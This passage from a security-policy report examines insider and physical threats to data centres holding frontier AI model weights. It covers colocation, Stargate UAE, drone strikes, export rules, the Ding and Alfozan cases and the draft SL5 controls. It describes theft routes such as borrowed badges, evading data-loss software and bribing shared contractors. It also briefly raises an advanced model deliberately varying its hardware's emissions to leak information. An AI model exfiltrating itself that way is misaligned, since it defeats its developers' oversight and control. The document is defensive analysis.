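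| A hyperscale provider's commercial region | The provider | The provider and its contractors | The site's country and the provider's home country |
| A government-only region | The provider, under the government customer's rules | The provider, often with nationality or clearance requirements | Usually the customer's own government |
| Leased or colocation space | The landlord for the building, the tenant for its own cage | The landlord for power and cooling, the tenant or a contractor for servers | The site's country and the home countries of the landlord and tenant |

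A dedicated site has one customer, but that customer may not own it. For example, Oracle runs the Abilene campus mainly for OpenAI, so Oracle has much of the control over who can open the servers. No other customer's staff have a reason to be at such a site, and the customer is important enough to negotiate its own access rules. But a spy or saboteur can easily find out what the building is for.

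In a commercial cloud region, a frontier model may run in the same hall as a supermarket's payroll. A technician there may not know what a particular server holds, which makes a targeted theft harder. But the provider is less likely to change its staffing for the developer, which is one of many customers.

Government-only regions reduce the number of people whom a foreign state could order or pressure. But their rules don't necessarily cover everyone who maintains the computers, as Microsoft showed when it used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. Most of a developer's customers can't use government-only regions, so these regions can't replace commercial ones.

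Which governments can legally compel a data centre's operator or staff depends on who owns it and where it is. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are abroad. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Any government can also give orders to people on its own territory. An American-owned data centre abroad is therefore subject to orders from at least two governments, and local staff remain subject to the host country's orders even if the owner changes.

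### American and Chinese tenants in one building

In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Sara Shah and Tal Feldman (2026) argue that a Chinese company doesn't need to hack an American AI developer if it can rent the space next door. An American company could be training its best models inches from a tenant bound by China's intelligence laws. They write that colocation, in which companies rent space in a shared data centre, accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman is a law student who worked as an AI engineer for the federal government.

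They give no source for either figure. The first counts buildings and the second counts computing capacity, so if both are right, about four-fifths of the world's capacity is outside colocation sites. Neither figure shows how many buildings have both American and Chinese tenants, or how many of those hold a frontier model. Shah and Feldman do not name such a building or describe a theft of this kind.

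Frontier training is unlikely to take place in a data centre shared with other tenants. IAPS describes clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips in specialised data centres, and a cluster of that size usually fills a whole site. A copy of a model that serves users is much easier to fit into a shared building. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example would fit on four servers with eight H100s each, which could easily go in a single cage.

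A Chinese tenant's engineer would normally have a badge for the building and a key to the tenant's own racks, but not to other tenants' cages. To attach a device to the memory in another tenant's server, the engineer would still have to get through a locked cage, open the server and avoid the cameras. Being close could help someone pick up stray electromagnetic signals, but this method is better suited to stealing a cryptographic key than a whole model.

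A tenant in a shared data centre has a good reason to be there every week, bring in equipment and get to know the guards. The people who work for several tenants may be a bigger weakness. Shah and Feldman write that short-term local contractors often swap servers during routine maintenance. If the same contractor repairs machines for a Chinese tenant and an AI company, the tenant could pay the contractor, who already has a key to the AI company's cage, instead of breaking in.

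Shah and Feldman also warn about flaws in virtualisation software and GPUs that let one customer see another's data. This is a risk when customers share a server, as they often do in a cloud, but colocation tenants normally have their own servers. Their warning about shared management and cooling systems applies more to colocation, because a fault in those systems or an attack on them could disrupt every tenant.

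Sites abroad raise the most concern. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions on facilities across Southeast Asia, and American companies are looking for space in the same markets. Space is so scarce that tenants accept whatever is available, and landlords rarely disclose who else is on the floor. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West because of limits on energy and permits, and calls those sites especially vulnerable.

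Overseas sites vary widely. Shah and Feldman think tampering is much easier away from American oversight, but they don't compare any sites, and a well-run building in Singapore could be harder to get into than a badly run one in Ohio. They recommend that developers at least find out who their neighbours are, which costs little and is useful even if the danger is smaller than Shah and Feldman think.

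### Stargate UAE

The largest overseas case is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced in May 2025 during a visit by President Trump. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

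Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the host, G42. His two roles could combine a cloud executive's access with an intelligence service's motive. But the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China to obtain American chips, and it would risk that supply if it stole a model. Neither Reuters nor the project's critics report that G42 has tried to steal one.

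It is unclear whether anyone will train frontier models there. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the site would connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which means serving models rather than training them. OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted on a forum (BenLurkin, 2026, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*). A site that only serves models would still hold complete copies of their weights.

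The security terms have changed since the announcement. In May 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the US would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE only with operators and cloud providers it had approved. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) quotes his examples, which included Google, Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. The UAE also signed an assurance agreement with the US, and Core42, G42's cloud division, designed what it calls a "regulated technology environment". Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said this environment includes physical measures meant to stop people from diverting chips, and controls on who can log in to the systems.

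In July 2026, the US government made it much easier to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets the Emirati government, G42, Core42 and certain American companies obtain these chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or must apply for approval. The rule's explanatory text sets conditions on who may receive chips, but none on how a site must guard model weights.

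Critics think this gave away the government's main way to insist on security. The Bulwark's *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* argues that companies can now host leading models on Emirati territory without the promised restrictions, and that this makes theft of the weights far harder to prevent. But in The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026), Al Kaissi calls it "inaccurate" that his company will relax its security, and says it will still carry out the design it developed with help from the US government and Microsoft.

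Both could be right, because a company can keep its safeguards after a government stops requiring them. The Bulwark overstates the change when it says the administration removed "all restrictions", since the rule keeps controls on harmful uses and puts a time limit on G42's approval. But outsiders can't check Al Kaissi's claim, and his description is mostly about chips. A system that accounts for every chip might not detect someone copying a model from one of them.

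G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status after 6 April 2027 unless they have become US companies or the Commerce Department renews it. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a clause and didn't know how the companies could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake to American investors. Either change would give US authorities more power over the company, but the building would still be in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati government has authority over the people on site.

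### The drone strikes of March 2026

After US and Israeli airstrikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a site in Bahrain damaged it too. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. These were the war's first physical attacks on Gulf data centres, and they were not attempts to steal data.

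AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres meant to keep a single failure from stopping the whole region. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE (Goel, *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*, 2026). Several Emirati banks had outages at the same time, but it was unclear whether the strikes had caused them. AWS at first expected to need at least a day to restore power and connectivity (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026).

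A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it couldn't recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that most customers had moved before the losses became permanent, some using backups.

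These were ordinary cloud regions, and AWS did not report any loss of model weights. A developer that lost a serving site in this way would have an outage but could load the model elsewhere. Losing a training site would be worse, because the developer might wait months for another cluster of the same size. It would also lose the training run if it had kept every checkpoint on site.

An attack could also make theft easier. Firefighters and salvage crews have to get in quickly, power cuts can disable cameras and locks, and the owner may not be able to account for every drive. Some drives may still have been usable even though AWS couldn't recover some data. Encryption should protect a missing drive as long as the keys were stored elsewhere.

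In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the right area, near Al Dhafra Air Base. Reuters later reported, citing anonymous sources, that the UAE would probably replace the single large campus with a network of data centres across the country and was considering air defences and underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

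### US rules that tied weights to places

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential not to "offshore this critical technology". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

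CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the rule's guidelines for data-centre operators that wanted a general authorisation for chips. These operators could store controlled weights in listed close partner countries. They could also store them in most other countries if the site met the rule's security requirements and its owner or operator, or that company's parent, was headquartered in a listed country. China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau were off limits. Operators needed permission to train an advanced model outside the listed countries, but not to serve one.

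The security requirements were unusually specific for an export rule, though they dealt unevenly with people who already had access to the building:

| Requirement | Likely effect on a person at the rack |
|---|---|
| Weights on devices that no other organisation uses | Prevents shared servers, but allows a rival company in the next cage |
| A limit on how fast data can leave through each interface | Slows a copy over the network, but not a drive that someone carries out |
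| No windows in server areas, and constant patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response | Mostly keeps out intruders |
| Hardware and software that detect and defeat tampering | Could stop a planted device, if the operator's method works |
| Vetting of everyone with unescorted access, including for past work for the Chinese state | Reduces the number of likely recruits |

The rule also set stricter conditions for any interface through which someone could extract the weights within six months. A connection of about one megabit per second, much slower than most home broadband, is enough to extract a two-terabyte model in that time, so an operator would have needed to restrict almost every link to the machines. The rule would still have allowed the arrangement that worries Shah and Feldman, because it required separate devices but not a separate building.

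No company ever had to follow the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would not enforce it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes. The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Shah and Feldman describe a separate Commerce Department measure that would have restricted the sale of Chinese equipment for data centres inside the United States. The Trump administration shelved it in early 2026, in their view to avoid antagonising Beijing after a dispute over rare earths. The measure would have reduced the risk of altered components at domestic sites. IAPS warns that components from other countries may be vulnerable too, so a ban on Chinese equipment would not have removed the risk.

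### What an export licence depends on now

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is instead meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know the data centre gives companies based in China, Macau or an embargoed country more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

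The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of chip diversion higher than normal. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. Chips for the UAE need a licence unless only approved companies are involved.

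Exporters must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns and controls them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a site later begins to give a Chinese company computing above the threshold, the restriction can apply to chips already there. These checks might help an American developer learn more about neighbouring tenants, or discourage a landlord from taking a large Chinese AI company as a tenant. But a Chinese company renting one cage of modest servers would be well below the threshold, and its staff would still have a reason to enter the building.

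The same rule removed the control on weights and the authorisation scheme for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The main conditions now concern where chips go and who uses their computing power. Some licences also require physical security. The law firm Pillsbury lists it among the conditions of a January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China. That condition protects the chips from misuse, but it does not protect an American developer's model in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi.

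### Spreading sites out

Some arguments for building abroad are also about security. A developer with sites in several countries can keep working after a fire, a power failure or a war in one of them. The AWS customers who had copies outside the Gulf were much better off than those who relied on several zones in Bahrain.

More sites also mean more places to steal from. Suppose, for illustration, that each site had a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year and a 2 per cent chance of a theft, all independent. A second site would cut the chance of losing everything from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent, but raise the chance of at least one theft from 2 per cent to almost 4 per cent. In a war the chances of destruction aren't independent, because the same attacker can hit several places at once, as Iran did in the UAE and Bahrain, so the distance between sites matters more than the number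 of sites.

A developer can get much of this resilience without the extra risk by keeping an encrypted backup of the weights in a distant country and the keys at home. Nobody needs to read the backup until something goes wrong, whereas a site that runs the model needs readable weights. Resilience is therefore a stronger argument for distant backups than for live copies in places where a hostile or curious government has power over the staff. Customers' demand for fast service is a better, though commercial, reason to keep live copies there.

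If the UAE turns its campus into a network of smaller sites, the network will be harder to destroy in one attack but may be less suitable for a single very large training run, which needs its chips close together.

Keeping all frontier models in the United States would not eliminate insider risk. Technicians in Texas also open servers, some have debts that make them easier to bribe, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit them or threaten their relatives abroad. However, no foreign government can lawfully order staff at a domestic site to cooperate, American police can investigate, and drone strikes are much less likely. A bribed technician could do much the same damage at home or abroad, so a developer that moved its models to the United States but kept the same repair arrangements would reduce the risk from the host government far more than the risk from technicians.

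## What recorded incidents show

No public case shows anyone taking a frontier model's weights through physical access to a data centre. Gladstone AI's third-hand account of a theft at a leading company's AI data centre is too vague to count as an exception.

The better-documented cases involve an engineer who copied documents over a network, a recorder in a conference room, a bomb plot and a battery fire. They are still relevant because data centres also rely on badges, cameras and careful contractors.

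### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to help develop software for its AI data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the data centres, and he copied more than 500 files to a personal cloud account. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* describes their contents, including the design of Google's TPU and GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets it lists do not include model weights.

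| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts uploading confidential files |
| June 2022 | A young Chinese technology company offers him the job of chief technology officer |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and joins meetings with the company's investors |
| Spring 2023 | The uploads end, and he is soon running his own AI company in China |
| November 2023 | He presents his company at an investor conference in Beijing |
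| December 2023 | Google questions him about uploads, another person scans his badge while he is away, and he resigns |

Google used data loss prevention software to detect confidential material leaving its network. According to the indictment, summarised in the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, Ding evaded it by copying data from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs. The files were tiny compared with a model's weights, so a limit on outgoing data would probably not have stopped him either.

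Google showed no sign of suspicion until more than 18 months after the first upload. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* reports that an internal investigator confronted Ding in December 2023 after an alert about some uploads. Ding allegedly replied that he wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave.

The same month, a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge three times at the entrance to his building, so the access log showed Ding at work in California while he was in China. At the trial, prosecutors said the colleague was one of Ding's former interns, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

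Google uncovered the trick by reviewing surveillance footage after the engineer's resignation, when it had also learned about his presentation in Beijing, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). Google already had the footage but apparently had no reason to compare it with the log until it suspected him.

The same weakness could matter more in a data hall. A badge reader identifies the badge rather than the person carrying it, so someone who borrowed a technician's badge would appear in the log as the technician. Google could correct its record only because it still had the footage.

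A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence about the Chinese government but upheld the theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The case is therefore good evidence that a trusted engineer will steal for business reasons, but much weaker evidence of a Chinese state operation.

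Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Max Hodak had argued that the threat of prison would keep a cloud company's executives from stealing a customer's model. Ding's sentence was far below the maximum of ten years for each theft count, so the threat may be weaker than Hodak assumed. But Ding's lawyers said he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States.

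Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October 2026, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. His trial has not begun, and most of the public details come from prosecutors and OpenAI.

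On 30 September, OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television about two days earlier, according to *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026). The device encrypted what it stored. Investigators later found a similar device in Alfozan's bag.

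The conference room had no camera. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The company fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

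Prosecutors later said that Alfozan's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) adds that he allegedly uploaded some of them to Dropbox and made transcripts with AI. If the prosecutors are right, the device that OpenAI found after two days can't have made most of the recordings, and the spying went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

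This is the closest recent case to the physical route that RAND calls planting portable devices. Alfozan had a legitimate reason to be in the building but not in the room, much as a technician may have a reason to be in a data hall but not to open a particular server. But planting a recorder takes only a USB port and a few seconds alone, while reading a server's memory takes far more skill and time. The case shows how easily an employee can hide a small device, but it offers little evidence on whether such a device could capture weights.

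It is unclear who would have received the recordings. Prosecutors say Alfozan was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. His lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. On 24 November, a magistrate judge approved his release on a $1 million bond, and jury selection is expected to begin on 20 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

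US authorities have previously alleged state recruitment more directly. In the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and Saudi National Charged*, an FBI official accused the defendants of obtaining private data about dissidents and critics "under the direction and control of the government of Saudi Arabia". That case involved users' data, but an intelligence service that recruits social media staff could also approach people who maintain AI servers.

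### Attacks from outside

In April 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia and believed this would disable most of the internet. He had no inside access. A member of the public reported his posts on a militia forum, and an informant introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives dealer. The devices Pendley received were harmless. He pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence.

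Pendley's plot shows that someone wanted to destroy a data centre, but it didn't test any of the building's defences. He failed because he discussed his plan with strangers. A careful insider would not need to buy explosives or post on a forum, so the FBI would have fewer chances to discover the plan.

Threats have become more common as AI has become more controversial, though the recent American cases were not attacks on data centres. The Justice Department's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a man accused of travelling to San Francisco in April 2026 to kill the chief executive of a major AI company. He allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at a home and tried to set fire to a related business. Bloomberg Government reports that someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data centre.

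The Iranian drone strikes in the Gulf did damage data centres, but they were acts of war and are no evidence about insiders.

In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data-centre professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure. The survey measured what professionals worry about, so it can't show how often insiders cause security incidents.

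### The fire in Daejeon

Contractors can cause major damage by accident. On 26 September 2025, workers were moving lithium-ion backup batteries away from the servers at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon when one caught fire. The fire took more than 600 government systems offline, including postal and identity services.

It also destroyed a storage system that held about 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files and had no backup elsewhere. That is about as much data as 60 full training snapshots of the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. Police blamed the way the work was done, including a failure to cut all the power first.

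The workers had a legitimate job in the building and needed no access to data. Nobody has suggested that the fire was deliberate, so background checks would not have prevented it. Safer working procedures might have, and a copy in another building would have saved the files.

The fire is also relevant to sabotage, because someone could start a similar one deliberately and make it look like the result of careless work. Investigators would then have to work out whether it was deliberate or accidental after the fire had destroyed much of the evidence.

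### The disputed server chips

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had secretly added tiny chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The servers would have arrived at data centres with the alleged chips already installed, giving attackers a way in.

Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied Bloomberg's report. US and British government agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials, and Supermicro said an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its story. Nobody has publicly produced one of the alleged chips for independent examination.

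The claim therefore remains unconfirmed and should not count as a case. The memory attacks of 2025 show that altered hardware is a real possibility, but they aren't evidence that Chinese agents altered these servers.

### Why a theft might stay secret

Developers often have little legal reason to disclose even the thefts they notice. IAPS wrote that most AI companies did not have to report incidents, although governments have since adopted or proposed some reporting duties.

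OpenAI had a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, without a connection to a foreign government. The public learned of it from a newspaper in 2024.

OpenAI may well have been right about the attacker. But intelligence agencies are better placed than a company to recognise a foreign operation, and they can't compare an incident with others if they never hear about it. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI reported the recorder to the FBI and made a public statement about two weeks after finding it.

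General disclosure laws fill only part of this gap. More than 50 state breach-notification laws and some federal rules can require data-centre operators to disclose incidents. The state laws mainly protect personal information, such as customers' names and account numbers, and model weights don't normally qualify. The main federal rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose incidents that would matter to their investors. A theft of model weights from a private AI company might therefore not be covered by the state laws or the main federal rule.

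Incidents are also less likely to become public when a developer rents its computing capacity. If a provider discovers that a technician opened the wrong server, it may tell the developer privately or treat the matter as a staff problem. Both companies could lose customers by announcing the incident, and their contract may require them to keep it confidential.

Data-centre companies also share reports of threats privately through an industry group called IT-ISAC, and regularly talk to the FBI's field office in Northern Virginia. Officials and security managers may therefore know of incidents that outsiders don't.

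### What silence can and cannot prove

The lack of public cases is still evidence, but its strength depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a theft of frontier weights from a data centre had already happened:

| Chance that such a theft would be public by now | Chance that one has happened, given that none is public |
|---|---|
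| 90 per cent | About 1 per cent |
| 50 per cent | About 5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | About 9 per cent |

The lack of reports is very reassuring if most thefts come to light, but it should hardly change anyone's mind if only one in ten does. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but the incentives to keep quiet and the long delay in Ding's case make it hard to defend the top row's assumption that most thefts come to light.

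The lack of recorded incidents is stronger evidence about some harms than others. Customers notice when a large data centre stops working, so a successful bombing or a long outage would be difficult to hide, even if the operator could disguise its cause. Quiet copying and slow corruption of a training run might produce no visible event. The lack of records is also stronger evidence about careless attackers than about intelligence services, which plan for years and try to leave no trace.

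Frontier models have also been valuable enough to attract such attackers for only a few years. A clean record over that time is weak evidence of what will happen when stolen weights are worth much more, or when the attack methods published in 2025 and 2026 are better known.

### Insiders with security clearances

US national security agencies have a longer record of insider incidents. Clearance applicants must answer questions about their debts and foreign contacts, which Microsoft's published standard checks do not cover. Some people who passed this stricter vetting still betrayed their employers.

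*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists well-known examples of insiders. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, hid his spying for decades. Ana Montes was a military intelligence analyst, and Chelsea Manning was an army analyst in Iraq. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin worked for contractors. Their motives ranged from money to conscience.

These examples show that vetting does not remove the risk, but famous cases can't be used to estimate a rate. About four million people hold US security clearances. At the invented rate used earlier, one person in 10,000 each year, there would be roughly 400 cases a year among them. Far fewer reach the courts, so that rate is probably too high for cleared staff unless most cases go undetected.

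If five cases a year became public, the known rate would be one in 800,000 clearance holders. At that rate, the chance of at least one case a year among 2,500 data-centre workers would be about 0.3 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at the invented rate. The lower figure leaves out everyone who was never caught, and it comes from people who passed stricter checks than most data-centre staff. But many clearance holders handle secrets that a foreign government would pay for, while most data-centre workers can't reach readable weights. The comparison is a good reason to plan for a corrupt insider, but it doesn't do much to show where the yearly chance falls between 0.3 and 22 per cent.

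## Proposed controls on staff, buildings and machines

An operator can make insider theft harder by choosing and supervising staff more carefully, changing the building, or using machines that keep the model weights unreadable even to someone who opens the hardware. The draft SL5 standard combines all three.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote version 0.1 of the document, dated March 2026, for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with a technical team of about 100 people from AI developers, government and colocation companies. They thank OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who had answered Habryka's criticism, but add that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

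The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This requires suitable buildings and chips to exist already, so the draft starts with measures that take years to prepare. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Later versions will add many ordinary controls, so a gap in version 0.1 may not remain in the finished standard.

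One main use for a network with no outside connections would be at a developer whose models do much of its AI research. Such a developer may gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could keep the model on this closed network. The systems that train, run or study the protected models would be in isolated areas of the network called weight enclaves. Researchers' computers and most experiments would be outside the enclaves but on the same network.

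### Five levels of staff

The draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary company access (SenL-1) to custodians of the weights (SenL-5):

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Confidentiality agreement, acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Questionnaire, closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
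| SenL-4 | Questionnaire, interviews with the person and their references, closer monitoring | Giving notice of travel, accepting that some actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4, with intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving the job |

The questionnaire is a private version of the SF-86, the form that applicants for US security clearances fill in, so it could cover debts and foreign contacts, which Microsoft's published standard checks leave out. Everyone would also be screened again every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, so a contractor whose six-month job turned into five years of work would be rechecked several times.

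The entry rules would change daily work more. Protected information may be processed and stored only in areas called Red Zones, and reached over the network only from those areas. Two authorised people must be present in them at all times. Anyone not at SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' engineers, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and the operator logs what they do.

Even technicians who come in every day could no longer work alone, so a technician who wanted to fit an interposer to a server's memory would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

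At the invented rate used earlier, one person in 10,000 agrees to help a thief in a given year. If two colleagues decided independently, the chance that both would agree in the same year would be one in 100 million. But either could recruit the other. If a corrupt worker recruited a partner one time in ten, the chance for the pair would be about one in 50,000, or 2,000 times higher. The value of the two-person rule therefore depends mainly on how hard it is to recruit a colleague. Rotating the pairs helps because partners have less time to build trust.

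The rule offers less protection against the provider's management, which could put two obedient employees on the same shift. A developer could prevent this by insisting that one member of each pair work for the developer, but version 0.1 doesn't require it.

Version 0.1 also requires trusted escorts but doesn't require them to understand the work they supervise, so it could repeat one of the problems with Microsoft's digital escorts.

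The most sensitive commands, such as those involving protected models or their encryption keys, need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. An operator can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person's part works alone. Someone who took an encrypted drive out of the building would then need both parts to read it.

### Buildings modelled on intelligence facilities

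ICD 705 is the US intelligence community's directive on building and running rooms for its most sensitive information. Thiergart and colleagues adapt parts of it to AI data centres. The parts a site needs depend on whether it is guarding mainly against theft of weights and keys or also against sabotage and the theft of research methods.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form a continuous barrier, without windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, where they prove their identity in more than one way while sensors check that nobody has followed them in. This would make it much harder for someone to badge in for an absent colleague, as happened in the Ding case while Ding was in China. The identity check would work best if it included something a person can't lend, such as a fingerprint, because people can lend a PIN as easily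 as a badge.

Alarm sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Under ICD 705, guards must respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. Running accelerators hold readable weights, so the shorter limit seems right for a data hall. The TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes at the machine, so guards would probably reach an intruder in time, but a technician with permission to be there would not set off the alarm.

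The draft also requires shielding against spies who pick up stray electromagnetic signals, with one layer around the room and another around racks that process protected models. The rack shielding must reduce signals by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, which cuts their power to one ten-billionth. This would help against a hostile tenant on the other side of the wall or a receiver hidden elsewhere in the hall, but it can't stop a technician who has opened the rack. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send out information. They have not decided whether racks need the full 100 decibels.

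Wireless equipment, microphones and conferencing cameras are banned from Red Zones. Version 0.1 doesn't make clear whether the ban covers fixed security cameras. Removing those from the data hall would be a mistake, since footage can show what two people did together when both have reason to lie about it.

The building rules would also apply outside the data hall. A researcher's office in San Francisco would have to meet them if its computers could reach protected information. This would stop staff from keeping model weights on laptops at home, but companies would have to rebuild offices, and remote work would become much harder.

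Red Zones do less to prevent sabotage of the power and cooling equipment outside the data hall. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate the power, cooling and fire-suppression systems that several Red Zones share. The cheap attack that Gladstone AI reported might still work unless a site separately protects the equipment outside the hall.

### Accelerators that don't trust the server

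In current servers, the host processor handles the weights in readable form before they reach the accelerators, and attackers can access its memory with cheap equipment. The SL5 draft would remove this weak point by having the accelerator protect itself.

The weights would reach the server encrypted. The accelerator would first prove that it was genuine and running approved low-level software. It would then block the host's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the weights and do the calculation. It would encrypt any outgoing data before giving the host access again. Someone with an interposer on the host's memory would capture only encrypted data, and the keys would be in a separate part of the accelerator that the host could not read.

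Links between accelerators would carry only encrypted data. Tamper protection would cover each accelerator's processing cores and memory, because both hold unencrypted data during a calculation. An accelerator that detected tampering could erase its secrets. A technician might trigger this by accident during an ordinary repair, but that would be tolerable, since the developer could reload the weights after checking the machine.

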